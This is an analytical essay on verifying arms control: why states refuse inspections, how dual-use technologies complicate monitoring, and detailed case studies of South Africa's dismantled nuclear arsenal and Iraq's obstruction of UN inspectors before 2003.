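The danger of admitting inspectors depends on what else is near the things they need to see. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) at a few large plants. They would have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into weapons, because the work is small in scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the nuclear deal with Iran had thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but none of the military bases. Inspectors also have less to discover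 in a country where a free press reports on the armed forces and civilian firms own the sites than in one where the military owns them and the government conceals the state of the economy.

### Navies, armies and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, whose rulers feared that inspectors would help overthrow them, and on two rivalries between great powers. Between the world wars, treaties signed at Washington and London limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies or newspapers would notice it. Armies and air forces were harder to watch because conscripts could fill new units quickly and civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers.

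The Allies had shown that inspections could work by supervising Germany after 1919, but Britain did not want them on its own territory. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors would find some stocks of war material at "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little that guarantee was worth. Britain therefore refused in order to hide a shortage of weapons, although an observer would normally suspect a state that refused inspections of hiding too many.

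In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials eventually realized that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would let Soviet inspectors into American weapons plants. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections. By then Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk, concluding that their military opposed inspections mostly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Revealing these would be embarrassing but would not change the balance of power. Governments can therefore misjudge how much inspections would harm their security, because the people who estimate the harm may be trying to avoid embarrassment.

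Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of all global arming in the past two centuries. This figure measures the size of those races, not how much arming the conflict between transparency and security caused. It includes the Cold War, which they call the most expensive arms race in history, so it would be large whatever had caused that race. They argue more modestly that the conflict was severe at times in all three settings, so it is probably common enough to explain a substantial portion of failed arms control.

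Some governments stay closed because they are not interested in an agreement. The political scientist Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks this is true of today's great powers, whose leaders are not alarmed enough by the consequences of having no deal. Each also worries that if it seems eager, the other side will demand political concessions in return for arms control. A government with no violations and few secrets might well have the same worry about inviting inspectors unprompted.

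### When doubt protects a weak state

A weak state might refuse inspections even if they were cheap and always accurate. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may try to acquire advanced weapons and a big power that must decide whether to attack it without knowing whether the attempt succeeded. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always attacks, or an opportunist, which attacks if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed.

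Suppose an opportunist would gain 2 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 3 by attacking an armed one. It attacks if it thinks the chance of weapons is below 40 percent. A small state that it thinks is 50 percent likely to be armed is safe, because an attack would lose 0.5 on average. If inspectors then prove that the state has no weapons, the opportunist attacks, because it would gain 2. Baliga and Sjöström call the protection that the state had from this uncertainty "deterrence by doubt".

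The model has a stable outcome in which armed and unarmed states both refuse inspections, so nobody learns anything from a refusal. If armed states invited inspectors to confirm their weapons and frighten off the opportunist, a refusal would show that a state was unarmed, and Grossman's logic would apply again. But there is a small chance that the small power's leader is what the model calls a "crazy" type, who might share weapons with terrorists, and inspectors cannot check intentions. A leader who chose to reveal weapons might look like this type, which the big power would rather attack than leave armed.

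In another stable outcome, others always learn whether the small power is armed. This is worse for anyone who wants fewer weapons, because the small power always tries to arm. It knows that opportunists will attack if they find out it is unarmed, and it can admit inspectors only if it succeeds in arming. An invitation to inspect is then evidence that the state has weapons. Forcing every state to open up could therefore encourage proliferation, and if weapons are expensive enough to develop, every type of big power prefers ambiguity.

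Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power send a tough or a conciliatory message before the small power decides whether to arm. In the outcome where the message matters, only opportunists send the tough one, which amounts to a demand for inspections. Hawks and doves have already decided whether to attack, so the information is of no use to them, and they would rather not give the small power a reason to arm. A weak state that gets such a demand is right to be nervous, because it comes from an opportunist that has not yet decided whether to attack.

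These results assume that a small state would want weapons even if it could not hide whether it had them. If weapons are so expensive that it would stay unarmed even when others could see this, the big power has no reason to tolerate ambiguity. The results also assume that the big power cannot make a believable promise not to attack. A small state with a strong ally or a reliable security guarantee would have much less need to keep others unsure about its weapons. Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Saddam Hussein's Iraq, but Coe and Vaynman side with research that finds no evidence that he was bluffing about his weapons.

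### Which technologies are hardest to open

Vaynman's later paper with Tristan Volpe, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examines why inspections are tolerable for some technologies and not for others. Almost every military technology has a civilian version, so Vaynman and Volpe ask how easy it is to tell the two apart (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). They coded 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, for a total of 29 cases.

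| Military and civilian uses | Breadth of use | Cases | Main obstacle to a deal | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy to tell apart | narrow | 2 | little | long-range missiles since 1970 |
| easy to tell apart | wide | 16 | inspectors see too much | warships, aircraft |
| hard to tell apart | narrow | 6 | inspectors must look closely | nuclear and chemical technology |
| hard to tell apart | wide | 5 | both | drones, cyber weapons, space technology since 1970 |

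Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". States failed to reach arms control agreements on almost everything in it, and the one exception, the ban on biological weapons, has serious verification problems.

Poor distinguishability lowers p in the earlier condition, because a visit to a factory that could be making either product reveals little. High integration raises c, because the same visit exposes many unrelated products and forces. Suppose that inspecting a nuclear plant has c = 2 and p = 0.5, and inspecting a drone factory has c = 6 and p = 0.1. With L = 10, the penalties that separate compliant states from cheaters run from 2 to 7 for the nuclear plant but only from 6 to 7 for the drone factory. A more thorough inspection of the drone factory would raise p but also c.

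Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Inspectors therefore need to examine plants very closely. States accepted this under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which most countries renounce nuclear weapons and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this was partly because nuclear plants are so isolated from everything else that even complete access would reveal little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but it raised no wider security concerns. It also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

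Space technology became much harder to inspect in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by then satellites served both conventional forces and commercial customers. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators often asked to include the American Space Shuttle. Washington said it would never use the shuttle as a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration concluded that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the disclosures from cooperative monitoring could pose an unacceptable risk. Three years later, the two governments still signed a treaty with on-site inspections of missiles.

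The two studies that Vaynman co-wrote give different reasons why the Soviet-American missile talks failed in 1964 but succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think military missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the missiles had moved into underground silos while the rockets grew larger and kept launching from well-known sites. Both changes happened over roughly the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

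Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves, as either high or low on each property, and another coder might rate some of them differently. They leave out components such as microprocessors because these are not weapons on their own. They say most of the technologies they exclude would count as hard to distinguish and widely integrated, but that states have also had less reason to limit them. Advanced chips would seem to have the same two problems if governments did want to limit their use.

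### What signing the Additional Protocol reveals

The additional protocol gives the IAEA wider access than ordinary safeguards, so in principle innocent states could set themselves apart by signing it. In an undergraduate economics thesis, *Rewriting the Rules of the NPT*, Pfundstein (2006) argues that this does not work because a state that declines to sign remains in the NPT and can still receive peaceful nuclear technology, which is also useful for building a bomb. A violator that fears the extra inspections can therefore refuse to sign without losing anything.

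If R = 0, no state with a positive secrecy cost signs, whether it is innocent or not, so an observer learns almost nothing from a refusal. A signature would be good evidence of innocence, because a violator would take on c + pL for no benefit. But the only states likely to sign are those with practically nothing to expose, such as countries without a nuclear industry, and few observers worry about them.

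Iran signed in 2003 while other governments suspected it of seeking nuclear weapons. Pfundstein infers that Iran must have thought the protocol unlikely to expose it (a low p). Refusing may also have harmed Iran. There was no formal penalty, but a government under suspicion can expect sanctions or worse, and in the example where R was 9, violators opened up even though inspectors would catch half of them. A government that signs can also obstruct inspectors later or withdraw.

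One of the two remedies Pfundstein's models suggest is to reward states that sign, for instance with trade agreements, and to have inspectors who are good at finding violations. For a state deciding whether to sign, losing a reward of 5 is the same as incurring a penalty of 5, so a reward can separate innocent states from violators just as a penalty can. But rewards are expensive for the observer. In the example with 100 states, it would have to reward the 80 innocent ones, whereas a penalty would fall on only the 20 violators.

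Her other remedy is a deadline after which the NPT would expel any state that had not signed. In her model, either everyone signs or the proliferator leaves and so identifies itself. But some innocent states with very valuable secrets might leave too. Expulsion would also free a state from the NPT's ban on nuclear weapons and the routine inspections that go with it, so observers would lose sight of the states they most wanted to watch. North Korea freed itself from both when it expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty the following month. Outsiders soon estimated that it might have as many as a dozen nuclear weapons.

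## South Africa: weapons dismantled first and shown afterwards

South Africa is the only country known to have built its own nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up. On February 26, 1990, President F. W. de Klerk gave written orders to dismantle six complete nuclear devices and an unfinished seventh. A ceasefire had taken hold in Angola, where South African forces had been fighting an army backed by Cuba and the Soviet Union, and the bombs were now an obstacle to ending South Africa's isolation. The government decided to keep them secret until it had joined the NPT.

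Engineers removed the highly enriched uranium, melted it into ingots and sent it about 15 kilometers from the bomb factory to the nuclear research center at Pelindaba. The factory was a building called Circle inside a vehicle testing ground. The shipments went at night, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that interviewed officials from the program. Military guards patrolled the road at first, but the state arms company withdrew them after a local resident demanded to know what was happening.

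South Africa joined the NPT on July 10, 1991. The last of the uranium reached Pelindaba on September 6, ten days before the safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect. In its initial report, on October 30, the government listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium but did not mention weapons. It did not have to, because new members need not declare how they used their material in the past.

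Inspectors soon suspected the truth. Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA team, recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, that nobody would make so much of this uranium just to fuel the country's research reactor. The IAEA had to keep its suspicions confidential, but the press learned of the stock anyway. In late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, charged that the government might have hidden some bomb-grade material from the agency.

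Before the admission, inspectors acting on tips from other governments had already taken samples at a disused test site in the Kalahari Desert and in abandoned buildings just outside the Pelindaba fence. South African officials readily arranged access but claimed not to know exactly what had gone on there, according to *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, by the IAEA safeguards officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos. A government that had kept a bomb could have done the same, so South Africa had so far done little to distinguish itself from a violator.

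On March 17, 1993, de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the program's documents. They finished on March 23, and the next day he told Parliament about the weapons and invited the IAEA to check his account. Waldo Stumpf, the head of the state nuclear corporation, later explained that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Two IAEA inspectors were at Pelindaba on the day of the speech, trying to resolve a puzzle in the uranium figures, and they first saw Circle the following day.

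### What the inspectors could see

No rule obliged South Africa to show anyone its former weapons program, so the three main visits that followed, between April and August 1993, were transparency visits. The government made a standing offer of access to every site connected with the program and, case by case, to other places. Perricos wanted this in writing and got a letter promising access "anytime, anyplace to anyone".

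Kelley (2020) recounts in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that the inspectors and the South Africans were wary at first. Most of the inspectors had spent almost two years in Iraq and expected to be lied to, and the South Africans had watched the IAEA destroy buildings there. Within a day or two, the two sides were cooperating.

The engineers at Circle had cut up the bombs' gun barrels, which fired one piece of uranium into another, but had kept the sections and a manufacturing file on each bomb. Inspectors could therefore match the numbers on surviving parts with those in the files. Nobody on the team read Afrikaans, the language of most of the papers, but a Norwegian inspector who had lived among Dutch speakers could make it out. He and Perricos spent about four days in a vault cross-checking.

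The team also found an explosives bunker near Potchefstroom that it had not known about. A metal fragment from the site carried a trace of highly enriched uranium, which surprised Kelley because the engineers there had been testing explosives without any bomb material. The inspectors asked how the parts had been made, without revealing what they had found. The South Africans replied that workers had shaped them on the same lathes as the bomb uranium. The answer was persuasive because the South Africans apparently did not know about the trace. It resolved the matter for Kelley, though he hopes the questions were not leading.

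South Africa also offered its missile program to the United States for inspection, and American personnel destroyed much of the country's capacity to build missiles.

Two subjects were off limits by prior agreement:

- Inspectors could not investigate the foreign suppliers of materials, equipment, computer codes or expertise. South Africa had obtained these things in breach of international sanctions, and the answers could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in the country.
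- Inspectors could not ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. The answers could have exposed the country's conventional forces soon after a costly war.

Kelley writes that inspectors thought these limits reasonable and that neither prevented them from reaching a conclusion. They needed to find out whether the bombs were gone and where the uranium was, and they could do that without knowing who had sold South Africa a furnace. People occasionally discussed the forbidden subjects in private anyway.

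The ban on discussing suppliers may still have done harm. In 1993 Circle was making magnets of a size and strength that suited uranium centrifuges. Kelley thinks this work may have helped the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold enrichment technology to Iran and Libya. A freer inquiry into South Africa's foreign dealings might have revealed more about this, but it would have revealed little about whether South Africa itself still had a bomb.

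Inspectors also had to protect the bomb designs, since the IAEA must not spread them. Kelley was the only IAEA employee cleared by a nuclear-armed state to see such designs, so he did the interviews about them, with help in June from a cleared Russian contractor. He then gave the director general a summary without the design details. Other governments therefore had to rely on the judgment of very few people.

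### Balancing the uranium

Inspectors could count the dismantled bombs only by tallying the uranium that had been in them, a method called material accounting. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235 (U-235), the kind needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant divides the uranium into a small amount of product with a higher concentration of U-235 and a large amount of waste with a lower one. The plant creates or destroys no significant amount of U-235, so the product and the waste together should contain as much as went in.

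Here is an invented example:

| | Uranium (kg) | Share of U-235 | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 100,000 | 0.711% | 711 |
| Product | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Waste | 99,600 | 0.35% | 348.6 |
| Unexplained | | | 2.4 |

The missing 2.4 kilograms is well within the error of measurement. There is so much waste that an error of 0.01 percentage points in its U-235 content changes the total by about 10 kilograms. If the true share was 0.34 percent, 12.4 kilograms are missing, and if it was 0.36 percent, the plant's output would appear to exceed its input by 7.6 kilograms.

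A cheat could exploit this. Suppose that the plant really made 455 kilograms of product and the government hid 55, about as much as one South African bomb contained. The waste would then hold only about 0.30 percent U-235. By declaring 0.35 percent, the government could make the books balance almost perfectly. Inspectors would catch it only by measuring the waste themselves or by finding records that contradicted the declaration. (A similar balance might one day be drawn up for the working hours of AI chips.)

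The uranium accounts at South Africa's two enrichment plants did not balance at first. In September 1992 the agency reported "apparent discrepancies", according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, and von Baeckmann and his co-authors say the figures could be read as a shortage of U-235. At the larger plant, which made fuel for power stations, the accountants had for a time entered standard values for the U-235 sent to the waste store, while the operators had logged much higher amounts. Samples of the stored waste showed the operators were right, and correcting the books removed most of the gap.

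The smaller plant, which had made the uranium for the bombs, was harder to check because nobody had kept exact accounts of its waste. Inspectors narrowed the gap in the figures by rechecking the records, especially those of uranium recovered after the plant closed. They then worked out how much the plant could have produced, using thousands of operating logs that showed, day by day, which units were running and how much uranium went in and came out. An inspector recalls in PNNL's oral history that the team reconstructed 15 years of operations with hand calculators. The result agreed with South Africa's declaration.

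The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that South Africa's enrichment plant, at its average rate of work, could have made about 60 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year. That would come to about 700 kilograms between 1978 and the plant's closure in early 1990, but it made only about 400 kilograms rich enough for the bombs, partly because it also produced reactor fuel. An outsider who knew only the average rate might have suspected South Africa of hiding 300 kilograms, enough for five bombs.

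The inspectors were lucky to have the logs. Perricos says the plant's staff had broken the rules by keeping 15 years of records. The team was allowed to take small samples of ink and paper out of the country, and laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, independently confirmed the dates. The inspector who worked through the logs never doubted them, because he came to recognize the writers' habits and did not think anyone could fake those.

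The uranium total also limits how many bombs South Africa could have built. Seven sets of uranium at about 55 kilograms each come to 385 kilograms, which leaves about 15 of the 400, far too little for an eighth bomb of the same kind.

### A month for the bombs, two decades for the uranium

Kelley estimates that inspectors spent about 30 person-days in the field on the weapons question. The logistics were simple, since they drove rental cars and stayed in ordinary hotels. Reviewing the enrichment figures and tracing the uranium took hundreds of person-days. The plants had left thousands of waste drums on a hill, containing old filters and other scrap with unknown amounts of uranium. To take a random sample, inspectors had to reach the drums at the back, among cobras and pythons.

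The fate of the weapons was clear within about six months of the first visit. The IAEA officially finished checking the correctness of the initial report in 1995. It monitored the program's machine tools until 2004, when inspectors revisited the main sites. It formally concluded in 2010, 19 years after the initial report, that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. Measuring some of the waste took until 2012, so the agency evidently did not insist on a perfect balance before reaching that conclusion.

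Some of this delay had little to do with doubts about South Africa. The IAEA draws such a conclusion only for states that have both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, and South Africa did not adopt the protocol until 2002. Other governments let South Africa keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection without waiting for the IAEA's conclusion. South Africa has used this uranium to make medical isotopes, and NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, reports that it still has civilian stocks of such material. A government cannot count on quick formal recognition of its innocence, but it may get the practical benefits much sooner.

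### The evidence that no longer exists

The IAEA had never verified the dismantling of nuclear explosives before, as NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023) notes, and by the time it was invited to do so, no explosives were left to inspect. South Africa said it had already destroyed the weapon components, drawings and software. Kelley's first lesson from the case is that nobody should destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analyzed, because otherwise inspectors have to rely on secondary, circumstantial data.

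The government had appointed the physicist Wynand Mouton as auditor to oversee the dismantling. He mostly oversaw the removal and return of the uranium, which engineers carried out carefully. Nobody independent oversaw the rest, which Kelley calls haphazard. Some parts simply went into storage, and the engineers paid little attention to computer codes. They also destroyed papers about implosion, a more efficient design that South Africa had studied but never built. This made it harder for inspectors to judge how far the implosion work had gone.

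It is uncertain when the bombs were dismantled. The Institute for Science and International Security dates the start of the work to July 1990. Kelley writes that the uranium was removed in 1991 but the bombs otherwise stayed intact at Circle until 1993, in case the government wanted to restart the program. If he is right, South Africa was a party to the NPT for about 20 months while it still had bombs that lacked only their uranium, which was under IAEA inspection a short drive away. The manufacturing files recorded when each bomb was destroyed and could have settled the question, but they are probably gone too.

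Inspectors helped to destroy the remaining papers. Once they had finished cross-checking, they did not want to leave detailed bomb records in South Africa, so they trucked the papers into the desert and burned them. Perricos acknowledges that he cannot guarantee there were no copies. Still, checking the papers before burning them was much better than the order the government had followed a few weeks earlier.

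The IAEA then lost its own detailed files on South Africa, probably in the late 1990s. There was no second set because the agency, unhappy at having lost control over the inspections in Iraq, had not shared the findings with any member state. Some of the files turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the next year. Anyone who doubted the result today would have to rely on published summaries and the memories of a few retired inspectors.

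The government may have had good reasons for destroying the designs early. A bomb design is dangerous in the wrong hands, and the government expected to lose power within a year or two. But it could have locked the designs away until inspectors arrived, as it did with the manufacturing files.

In South Africa the uranium accounts made up for much of the lost evidence, but would do so less well for a larger arsenal. In the invented example, an error of 0.01 percentage points amounted to 10 kilograms of U-235, a fraction of what one bomb contains. A program ten times the size, with the same percentage error, would have an uncertainty of about 100 kilograms, enough for two bombs of the South African type. Inspectors of such a program would have much more need to see the weapons intact.

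### The programs that nobody inspected

South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, notes that no international body verified how they ended (Heinonen, 2016, *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*). The government closed the chemical program before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995. The biological program violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which South Africa had ratified in 1975, and the government is said to have used the weapons it produced.

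The nuclear program, by contrast, had broken no treaty, because South Africa was outside the NPT when it built the bombs. South Africa was therefore open about weapons it had been legally free to make, but it did not invite a similar inspection of weapons it had been barred from making. The biological convention has no inspectorate to invite, but there was none for missiles either, and in that case South Africa had turned to the Americans. Observers should not have taken its openness about nuclear weapons as evidence that it was open about everything else.

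### Would a violator have done the same?

If South Africa had secretly kept one bomb, it would have been violating the NPT from July 1991, so it had far more to lose from discovery than from admitting to bombs it had already dismantled. It would also have had to account for 55 missing kilograms of uranium, either by forging years of daily logs in many people's handwriting or by destroying the logs and explaining why they were gone. The program employed about 300 people when it ended, any of whom might have talked, and many of them soon had to look for new jobs. Elections were also coming, and the likely winner, the ANC, had already accused the government of hiding uranium and would soon be able to question officials itself.

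In the earlier condition for separation, c ≤ R ≤ c + pL, suppose the secrecy cost (c) is 1, the penalty for refusing (R) is 3 and a caught violator's loss (L) is 10. If the logs gave inspectors a 50 percent chance (p) of finding a hidden bomb, a violator would lose 6 on average by opening and only 3 by refusing, so it would refuse. Without the logs, the chance might be only 10 percent. A violator would then lose 2 on average by opening, so it would let the inspectors in, as an innocent state would.

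So the invitation was probably a separating signal in 1993, but mostly because the plant's staff had kept records they were not supposed to keep. Joining the NPT and submitting a list of uranium in 1991 had been much weaker evidence, since a violator could have done both and left 55 kilograms off the list.

The admission was also less spontaneous than it looked. It came after leaks to the press and accusations from the ANC, and Perricos says that the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the subject itself. Staying silent was becoming harder, and a violator would have felt the same pressure, so the results of the inspections are better evidence of compliance than the decision to invite them.

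Von Baeckmann and colleagues concede that the IAEA's findings are somewhat uncertain, as they always are for a large nuclear program. According to South African History Online, some independent researchers still question whether South Africa disclosed all of its uranium production and foreign help. A few missing kilograms of uranium would not have been enough for the only kind of bomb South Africa had built.

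South Africa could be this open because its secrets had lost most of their value. The bombs used a crude design from the Second World War, the army had shown little interest in them, and the threat they were meant to deter had receded. Inspectors could not discover much that would help an enemy attack. South Africa kept the subjects most likely to do harm, foreign suppliers and delivery systems, closed, which lowered c while probably reducing p only slightly. Washington later held South Africa up as a benchmark for Iraq, but a government that still fears invasion, or still depends on the secrets at its military sites, would give up much more by being as open.

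## Iraq: disarmed and not believed

The United States compared Iraq with South Africa in January 2003, two months before invading. Since losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had owed the United Nations a full account of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. In November 2002 the Security Council gave it "a final opportunity" to comply, and inspectors returned after about four years away. The White House's *What Does Disarmament Look Like?* (2003) then held up South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan as models of successful disarmament because in each country the decision came from the top, national agencies had orders to carry it out, and the government was open with outsiders. According to the paper, the true test of cooperation was whether a government volunteered information before anyone asked for it.

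The White House found the opposite in Iraq on every point. Saddam Hussein's son Qusay controlled the Special Security Organization, which ran the concealment effort. Thousands of Iraqi personnel hid documents and shadowed about 200 inspectors. Minders, often former weapons engineers who knew what needed protecting, sat in on interviews. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 ran to about 12,000 pages but left old questions unanswered. In a newspaper article of January 23, *Why We Know Iraq is Lying*, Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice (2003), concluded from the contrast that Iraq was "a nation with something to hide".

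An unnamed senior official put the argument more bluntly to foreign reporters that day, asking why Iraq would go to such lengths if it had no gun (U.S. Department of State transcript, *White House Publication "What Does Disarmament Look Like?"*, 2003).

This is the separating argument that Iraq must be guilty because an innocent state would open up and Iraq has not. It holds only if opening up harms an innocent state no more than refusing does, which is the c ≤ R part of the earlier condition. The officials who made the comparison assumed that Iraq's secrecy cost (c) was as low as South Africa's.

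The White House paper also made its examples look tidier than they had been. South Africa would have failed the test in 1992, when it was still hiding its former bomb program from inspectors. Ukraine and Kazakhstan had inherited Soviet weapons that everybody knew about, so neither had to prove that it had no secret stock. Unlike Iraq's government, none of the three faced a U.S. effort to overthrow it.

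### Twelve years of inspections

Iraq had earned its reputation for lying. The ceasefire terms of 1991 let inspectors go anywhere and question anyone. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled missiles and chemical and biological weapons, while a special IAEA team handled the nuclear program. Kelley writes that Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and described only what the IAEA already knew. Within weeks, inspectors had found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. That September a mostly American team raided two office buildings and seized documents on the bomb program. Iraq let the team leave with the documents only after a standoff of several days in a parking lot.

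Some of the obstruction was pettier. The inspectors' site plans used building numbers that American analysts had made up. The Iraqis used the same numbers in their answers and refused to explain how they corresponded to the real ones in Iraqi documents, so inspectors spent a great deal of effort trying to match up the two systems.

UNSCOM destroyed most of the chemical weapons that Iraq declared. By March 1994 its teams had destroyed nearly 28,000 munitions and some 400,000 liters of mustard agent, according to *Chemical warfare agents destroyed, Special Commission reports* (1994). But Iraq had also kept undeclared weapons, which it destroyed itself in 1991, mostly in July, with no inspectors present and without adequate records. Doing so openly would have meant admitting that it had hidden them. Iraq's later claims that the weapons were gone were largely true, but it could not prove them.

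When Iraq did describe the secret destruction, parts of its account were false. It declared that 15 special missile warheads had arrived at Nibai at 10 p.m. on July 8, 1991, and that its forces had destroyed them there the next day. It produced a document to support this claim. UNSCOM checked aerial photographs taken on July 9 and saw no warheads or destruction. Because other Iraqi accounts proved correct, inspectors wondered whether to accept declarations that were partly wrong.

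Iraq made its largest admissions after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run much of the weapons effort, defected to Jordan in August 1995 following a family quarrel. Baghdad blamed him for the earlier obstruction and handed over a large batch of documents. Until then it had concealed parts of the nuclear program and most of the biological one. Even the new disclosures were incomplete. The records of chemical weapons production, for example, covered only seven months of 1988.

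Relations with the nuclear inspectors then improved, and Kelley describes the two sides as allies between 1995 and 1998. From 1994 on, the team made about 1,500 visits and interviews, many of them to check the serial numbers of machine tools. UNSCOM had a harder time, especially at sites connected with Saddam's security. In late 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for refusing to cooperate fully, and Iraq kept the inspectors out until 2002.

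When the inspectors came back, Iraq helped the nuclear team extensively. Kelley writes that Iraq's liaison office "worked tirelessly" for them because cooperation was the country's only hope of avoiding a war. Targeted inspections of Iraqi trading companies produced a huge cache of files, which showed that foreign claims of a revived nuclear program were wrong. Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspectors, was less satisfied, complaining about the conditions for interviews and Iraq's resistance to surveillance flights.

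The nuclear inspectors also had an easier question to answer. Enrichment plants are large, and years of sampling Iraq's waterways had shown no sign of secret plutonium production. There was no comparable check for biological or chemical weapons. Bacterial growth medium can spoil or be poured down a drain, and a shell can be blown up in the desert without any record, so no calculation like South Africa's uranium balance could make up for the missing records.

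### What the occupiers found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group took over the search. The group had more than 1,200 American and British experts and could go anywhere in the occupied country, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organization. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, writes in *Finding the Truth* that it worked from May 2003 to September 2004. The table compares Washington's charges with what the search established.

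| Weapons | Charge in January 2003 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1.5 tons of the nerve agent VX, 550 mustard shells and nearly 30,000 empty munitions unaccounted for | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; a few old munitions survived; no credible sign of new production |
| Biological | growth medium missing, enough for 26,000 liters of anthrax; mobile laboratories | Iraq destroyed its stocks after the 1991 war; no proof of any since |
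| Nuclear | attempts to buy uranium abroad | the program ended after 1991, and the ability to restart it decayed |
| Missiles | 13 recent tests beyond the permitted 150 kilometers | many programs had halted, but Saddam meant to rebuild long-range missiles |

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Saddam always intended to resume work on chemical weapons once sanctions were gone and conditions were right. The Congressional Research Service (2004) therefore concluded that Washington had been mostly wrong about Iraq's capabilities and probably right about Saddam's intentions. Despite these plans and a few leftover shells, Iraq was compliant on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It was not compliant on the range of its missiles or on its duty to declare everything.

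Even occupying Iraq did not produce a complete account of its weapons materials. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer told the Senate that he could not say definitively whether Iraq had sent materials abroad before the war, or answer every question about retained stocks, though he judged that none existed. In 2014 Iraq disclosed some kilograms of uranium compounds that the IAEA had apparently not known about when it cleared the country two years earlier.

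### Why a disarmed government obstructed inspectors

Coe and Vaynman think Saddam was protecting himself. Throughout the 1990s the United States covertly helped opponents who were trying to overthrow him, and he faced uprisings, coup plots and attempts on his life. The CIA placed its own people on inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with the plotters. Inspectors had good reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Organization was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and guarding him. Anyone who learned enough about it to rule out hidden weapons would also have learned how to get past his bodyguards.

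In recordings of Saddam's meetings, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq blocked were to sites that raised this concern. Some American intelligence analysts pointed out at the time that the regime might be worried about its safety, but senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of weapons.

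Blocked visits of this sort cannot show on their own whether a government is cheating, because one guarding weapons and one guarding its president would keep inspectors out of the same places. The case for regime security as the motive rests on the recordings, which Washington did not have before the war.

Saddam gave a different reason after his capture. He told FBI interrogators in 2004 that he had feared showing weakness to Iran, which Iraq had fought for most of the 1980s. Many writers took this to mean that he was bluffing, as in Baliga and Sjöström's "deterrence by doubt". Kelley calls this a mischaracterization, because Iraq was telling everyone as loudly as it could that it had no nuclear program. Saddam also had some reason after his fall to present a disaster as a strategy, so recordings made while he was in power are better evidence. But he could have feared showing weakness to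 Iran without bluffing. A government can truthfully announce that it has no chemical weapons and still not want foreigners to see how run-down its army is. The British Admiralty had a similar worry about exposing weakness in 1932.

Some of the gaps were probably not strategic. Iraqi officials often refused to describe a piece of equipment because, they said, the inspectors had destroyed it and ought to know what it was. This was obstructive, but Kelley concedes that the inspectors had been hasty. They feared that their mandate would soon end, so they smashed centrifuge rotors before anyone had studied how the designs had evolved. Where Iraq had destroyed weapons itself, it had lost track of the proof, and its officials might not know what had happened to a particular batch. The American official at the January briefing scorned the answer that something was lost, saying, "I don't believe that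 you lose weapons of mass destruction."

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the person giving orders cannot fully see what subordinates know or do. An official who had burned files without permission, for instance, would have had little reason to tell Baghdad, let alone the United Nations.

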